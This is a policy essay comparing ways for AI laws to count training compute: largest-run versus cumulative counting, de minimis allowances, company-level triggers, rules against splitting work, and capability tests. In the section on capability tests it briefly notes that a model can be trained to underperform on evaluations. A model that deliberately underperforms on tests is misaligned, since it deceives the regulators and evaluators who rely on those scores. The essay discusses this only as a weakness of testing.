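Counting only the largest run takes the least record-keeping. The company only needs to record the chips used, time and utilisation for one stage, and a cloud provider can confirm most of that. The rule also gives regulators a definite event to ask about.

The rule ranks models badly. The example model took 11.0 of compute to produce, yet it would rank below a model that used 8.0 in pretraining and had no further training. Lowering the threshold wouldn't correct the order. The rule also gives companies a reason to move work out of pretraining. Developers are already doing this for technical reasons, so a regulator could rarely tell avoidance from ordinary engineering.

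A cumulative rule based on ancestry counts each stage that contributed to the finished parameters once, however the company divided the work. A drafter still has to decide whether to include synthetic data and later updates, so the total in the example can be 11.0, 12.0 or 13.0.

The rule needs a record of each stage and the checkpoint it started from. Some developers already publish much of this. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the European Commission's hardware formula separately to four models. During each reinforcement-learning stage, 32 extra chips ran a model that scored the answers, and the report counts those chips separately. A regulator that decided scoring shouldn't count could subtract them without asking for new records.

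The rule's weak point is distillation, which passes on capability without passing on parameters.

### Inclusion by default and the 20% allowance

In their expert report to the Commission, Erben and colleagues also use a cumulative count, but they would include every technique until it meets their criteria for exclusion. They choose this default because no regulator can list future training methods. A developer therefore couldn't leave out a method it invents merely because the guidelines don't mention it. The two-question test settles doubtful cases.

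Their 20% allowance for minor items weakens this presumption. In the example, reinforcement learning makes up 14% of the 11.0 total, so the allowance would let the company leave it out. The total would then be 9.5, and the model would appear to be below the threshold.

The experts may not have intended that. They describe the allowance as relief from "detailed tracking requirements", which could mean that the company may estimate a minor item roughly but must still add it. But they also say that developers could reasonably exclude techniques below 20%, and a company at 9.5 would surely cite that passage.

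The allowance can also delay when a model counts as crossing the threshold. After the update, parameter updates total 12.0. Reinforcement learning and the update together make up 21% of that, so the company can no longer leave out both. If it leaves out only reinforcement learning, the total is 10.5. The model would therefore count as below the threshold at release and above it after a small update, although it had passed the threshold months before.

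A drafter could keep most of the saving in paperwork by making the company assume the worst about anything it doesn't track. If untracked items make up less than 20% of the total, then

total < tracked compute ÷ 0.8.

In the example, 9.5 ÷ 0.8 is 11.9, which is above 10.0, so the company would have to measure its reinforcement learning compute or notify. A company with less than 8.0 of tracked compute could skip the measurement, because its total would be below 10.0 even with the largest permitted remainder.

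### The industry guidance and its critics

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* allows much smaller omissions. It accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, and its examples are minor pieces of arithmetic within a model, not whole stages of training. In the example, 5% of 11.0 is 0.55, so reinforcement learning must still be counted. A 5% allowance could bring a model's reported total below the threshold only if its true total is between 10.0 and about 10.5, while a 20% allowance extends that range to 12.5.

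The guidance leaves out discarded branches and doesn't mention synthetic data, so the natural total for the example is 11.0. It also proposes that if several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best one in each period of, say, six months. This greatly reduces evaluation but not record-keeping, which shrinks only a little because the developer must still know which variants exceed the threshold.

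The developer could decide for itself which variant is "best". Suppose one variant has the highest average score and another scores slightly lower but is much better at finding software vulnerabilities. The developer would only be required to report the first. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may report other variants voluntarily, but a regulator concerned about cyberattacks would want the developer to be required to report the second too.

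Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose nearly the opposite rule, which counts all the compute a developer spends upstream of the finished system, including discarded branches, repeated calculations and the training of teacher models. They argue that a company could use any exclusion to hide work by assigning it to the excluded category. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the training of R1, another DeepSeek model that V3 partly learned from. Since R1 started from V3's base version, a rule like theirs also has to count shared work only once.

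In the example, this approach gives 14.0 at release and 15.0 after the update. It removes arguments over whether a losing branch was a failed experiment or part of a planned competition. But two companies could have different totals for identical parameters because one tried more ideas first. That is a real defect in a threshold meant to identify capable models. Casper and colleagues concede that it is often unclear which general research belongs to which model, so even the widest count doesn't end disputes over boundaries.

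Casper and colleagues make two exceptions. One covers open resources that a developer obtains free from others. If the example company had started from someone else's published base model, it would leave out the 7.0 for pretraining, and its total at release would fall from 14.0 to 7.0. They argue that records for open models are often inconsistent and that anyone can already use those models. They suggest still counting anything the developer itself released openly within, for example, six months before the new project began, though a company could avoid this by waiting longer to start.

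The other exception is for work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. It is meant to keep accounting rules from discouraging this work, and would require an auditable explanation of why the work didn't also improve capabilities. Erben and colleagues oppose such exceptions because safety training and capability training are hard to separate. Their position seems better for a compute count, since an exception would lead to disputes about the purpose of every large post-training stage.

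The more useful proposal from Casper and colleagues is an itemised report with a description, calculation and justification for each activity. A regulator could use it to work out every total in the second table. Casper and colleagues also want a separate cost threshold, because a developer can use less compute by replacing machine-generated data with human-written data, which costs more.

Cost has its own problems. It is unclear whether to include salaries and experiments. Prices also change: Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy about two and a half times as many operations after three years.

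### Whether compute tracks risk

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the compute total counted under all these rules is mostly not worth knowing. Small models often outperform much larger ones, better data and training methods can replace compute, and researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. No government has explained why its threshold is 10^25 or 10^26. Some known harms, such as models revealing private text they have memorised, occur far below either threshold.

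One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, which Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters, but by the design formula it used only about five times as much training compute, because it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion. The example still supports the objection, since the model with more compute did worse, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

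Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute only has to identify the leading models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, although smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. Compute is a reasonable way to identify this year's most advanced models, even though it is a poor guide to how dangerous any one of them is.

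Erben and colleagues answer Hooker in much the same way. They agree that neither threshold has a clear scientific justification. But they would use compute only to pick out the leading models, and rely on the Commission's power to designate small but capable ones. This is a good answer only if the regulator keeps moving the threshold and uses that power.

#### Efficiency gains

Efficiency gains give reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. The models that can be trained with 10^25 FLOP become more capable every year, which suggests lowering the figure to keep catching the same capabilities. But more companies can also afford that much compute, which suggests raising it so that the regulator can cope. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

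They found that a threshold tied to the largest run so far would be steadier. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would capture about 14 to 16 models a year. Hooker also prefers a moving threshold, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine several measures in a risk index.

A moving threshold is difficult because it makes a company's duties depend on what its competitors do. With a total of 12.0, the example model would be covered if the largest run had used 10^26 FLOP, but not if it had used 2 × 10^26. The company may not know how much that run used. A regulator could solve this by publishing a new threshold at fixed dates and applying it only to projects that start afterwards.

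The AI Act lets the Commission cite both better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but Heim has pointed out that hardware efficiency doesn't belong among them. More efficient hardware lowers the price of 10^25 operations without changing what a model can learn from them.

Dean Ball raises a different objection in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He argues that a threshold gives developers one more reason to find ways to use less compute. Erben and colleagues accept that thresholds create this incentive, but note that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models instead of reducing their total compute, so the incentive probably matters most for projects already close to the threshold.

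#### Compute used after training

The hardest objection to answer concerns inference-time compute, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the EU threshold and the revoked US order both exclude it. A capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. None of the totals for the example would show which kind of model the company had built.

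Epoch AI adds that a FLOP of training doesn't have the same effect at every stage. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, its probable starting point. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining. Part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer, but spending the extra training's compute on more pretraining instead would have changed little. A drafter might therefore want to give reinforcement learning extra weight in the total, but nobody yet knows what the weight should be, and it would probably change with each new method.

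Erben and colleagues leave this computation out because it happens downstream, but a regulator still needs a way to find a modestly trained model that becomes very capable when it runs for longer. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are useful for screening but that deployed models need separate rules. Of the twenty possible mechanisms Ansari rates, fifteen use technology that commercial providers already run, but none is adequate against a capable state that operates the model itself.

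### Count the developer instead of the model

A law can avoid questions about a model's ancestry by adding up everything a developer computes in a given period. In the example, the total is 15.0 plus the company's other training. The company would need to know only its total chip use, minus what it used to answer customers.

The result depends on when the work falls in the calendar year. Suppose the company finishes pretraining and generates its synthetic data in December, then does everything else the next year. Its totals are 8.0 in the first calendar year and 7.0 in the second, and neither exceeds 10.0. A rolling twelve-month total avoids this problem for projects that take less than a year. The rule also covers companies whose models each fall below a model-based threshold. For example, a company that trains 100 small models with 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP each has the same total of 15.0.

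In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies by their size instead of using compute as the main trigger. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They worry that each question about training compute has several reasonable answers, that states would choose different ones, and that companies would exploit the differences. One of their questions is getting harder to avoid. If a large model discovers a better architecture and its developer uses that architecture to train a small model, should the large model's compute count toward the small one's? The Commission's exclusion for lessons learnt by humans doesn't clearly settle this.

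Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any one model, such as poorly protected research secrets or a saboteur on the staff. And the law doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. At regular intervals, the company could disclose any new capabilities it has found in its systems, and it could report major decisions in between.

Spending still needs its own definitions. Under the sample wording, it is unclear whether a company that buys $3 billion of chips and uses them for four years should count the cost in the first year or spread it across all four. The wording also covers only work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models, so a company could dispute whether its work has that aim.

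A trigger this high would miss most models near the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, so all 15.0 × 10^24 FLOP in the example would cost about $10.5 million, around a hundredth of the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to concentrate on the five to ten US companies at the frontier, so they would mostly see missing the others as an advantage. They take seriously the possibility that dangerous capabilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer to it, but argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

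They also describe mixed triggers, such as a law that regulates all of a company's conduct once it has trained one model with 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 works partly this way, since its heaviest duties apply only to companies with both a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue. Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but a revenue threshold misses a start-up that spends billions before it sells anything.

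According to the legal publication Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. That would be another form of company-level regulation, and it would still need a test for membership.

### Borrow rules against splitting

A company that faces a spending or compute trigger could divide its work among subsidiaries to avoid it. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. In some cases of abuse, courts ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies, and US labour law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. That is plausible for a $1 billion trigger, but less so for a threshold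 that 165 models may exceed by the end of 2028.

Tax and banking law offer more precise examples. Under the step-transaction doctrine, US courts can tax several formally separate steps as one if they were parts of a single plan. A drafter could add a similar clause to a largest-run rule. If the example company had planned continued pretraining and reinforcement learning from the start, its run would total 11.0. If it had decided on them later, its largest run would still be 7.0, even though the model would be identical. The regulator would also have to find evidence of the plan.

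US rules on cash deposits depend less on intent. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they add up transactions made by or for the same person on the same day, whatever the reason for dividing them. Deliberately splitting deposits to avoid a report is a separate offence. A compute law could likewise automatically add up all training on the same parameters by companies under common control, and separately penalise arrangements made to defeat the count. It would group training by the model's ancestry instead of by day, so developers couldn't avoid the count by waiting between runs.

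The law would then need a definition of control. Under US bank holding company law, owning 25% of a class of voting shares counts as control, and the Federal Reserve can find control at lower levels if an owner has a controlling influence. A 25% test would therefore cover an equally owned joint venture.

Unrelated companies that work together need another rule. Casper and colleagues define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership. Two companies with a formal agreement therefore couldn't avoid the count by passing a model between them as a published checkpoint. The definition wouldn't cover an informal understanding, so the offence of deliberate splitting would still be useful.

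### Use capability tests beside compute

Since compute is only a proxy, a law could instead rely on tests of what models can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition that would change over time and be based on capabilities relevant to the risks. Such a definition could cover a model like the one in the example whether its total was 9.5 or 15.0. The company would need to keep test results and a record of which version it tested, but not a history of the model's training.

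Tests have drawbacks that compute doesn't. They come too late to trigger a notice before training. Erben and colleagues add that scores depend on how testers phrase the questions, that most tests cover narrow subjects, and that a developer can train a model to underperform. Combining many tests into one score reduces the problems of phrasing and narrow coverage, but a developer can still train a model to underperform.

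A trigger based on dangerous capabilities also gives companies a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public currently learns about these capabilities largely from developers' own investigations. A compute threshold can remove much of that incentive if companies that cross it must test for dangerous capabilities regardless of what they expect to find.

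This division of work fits with *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds serve different purposes. Compute is too indirect a measure of risk for deciding whether a company may go ahead with something dangerous, but regulators can use it to decide whose models need a closer look. Many developers' own safety policies have a similar second step. They set thresholds in advance for when a model needs deeper inspection or stronger safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

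For a drafter writing a new rule, the best trigger for notice and testing is cumulative compute by ancestry, including compute used for private synthetic data and later updates. This measure corresponds closely to the finished model, and a company can estimate it before training. The company should list discarded branches separately, outside the total, so the regulator can see how much work is excluded. Test results should then determine what safeguards the model needs. Company-wide duties, such as protecting research secrets, are better tied to the company's size.

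The law also needs a way to change the measure itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, recommends that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as update its value. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would not make the count include a technique it leaves out. A statute could therefore define the purpose of the count and let the regulator revise the list of included techniques. Each revision would apply only to projects that start after it takes effect.
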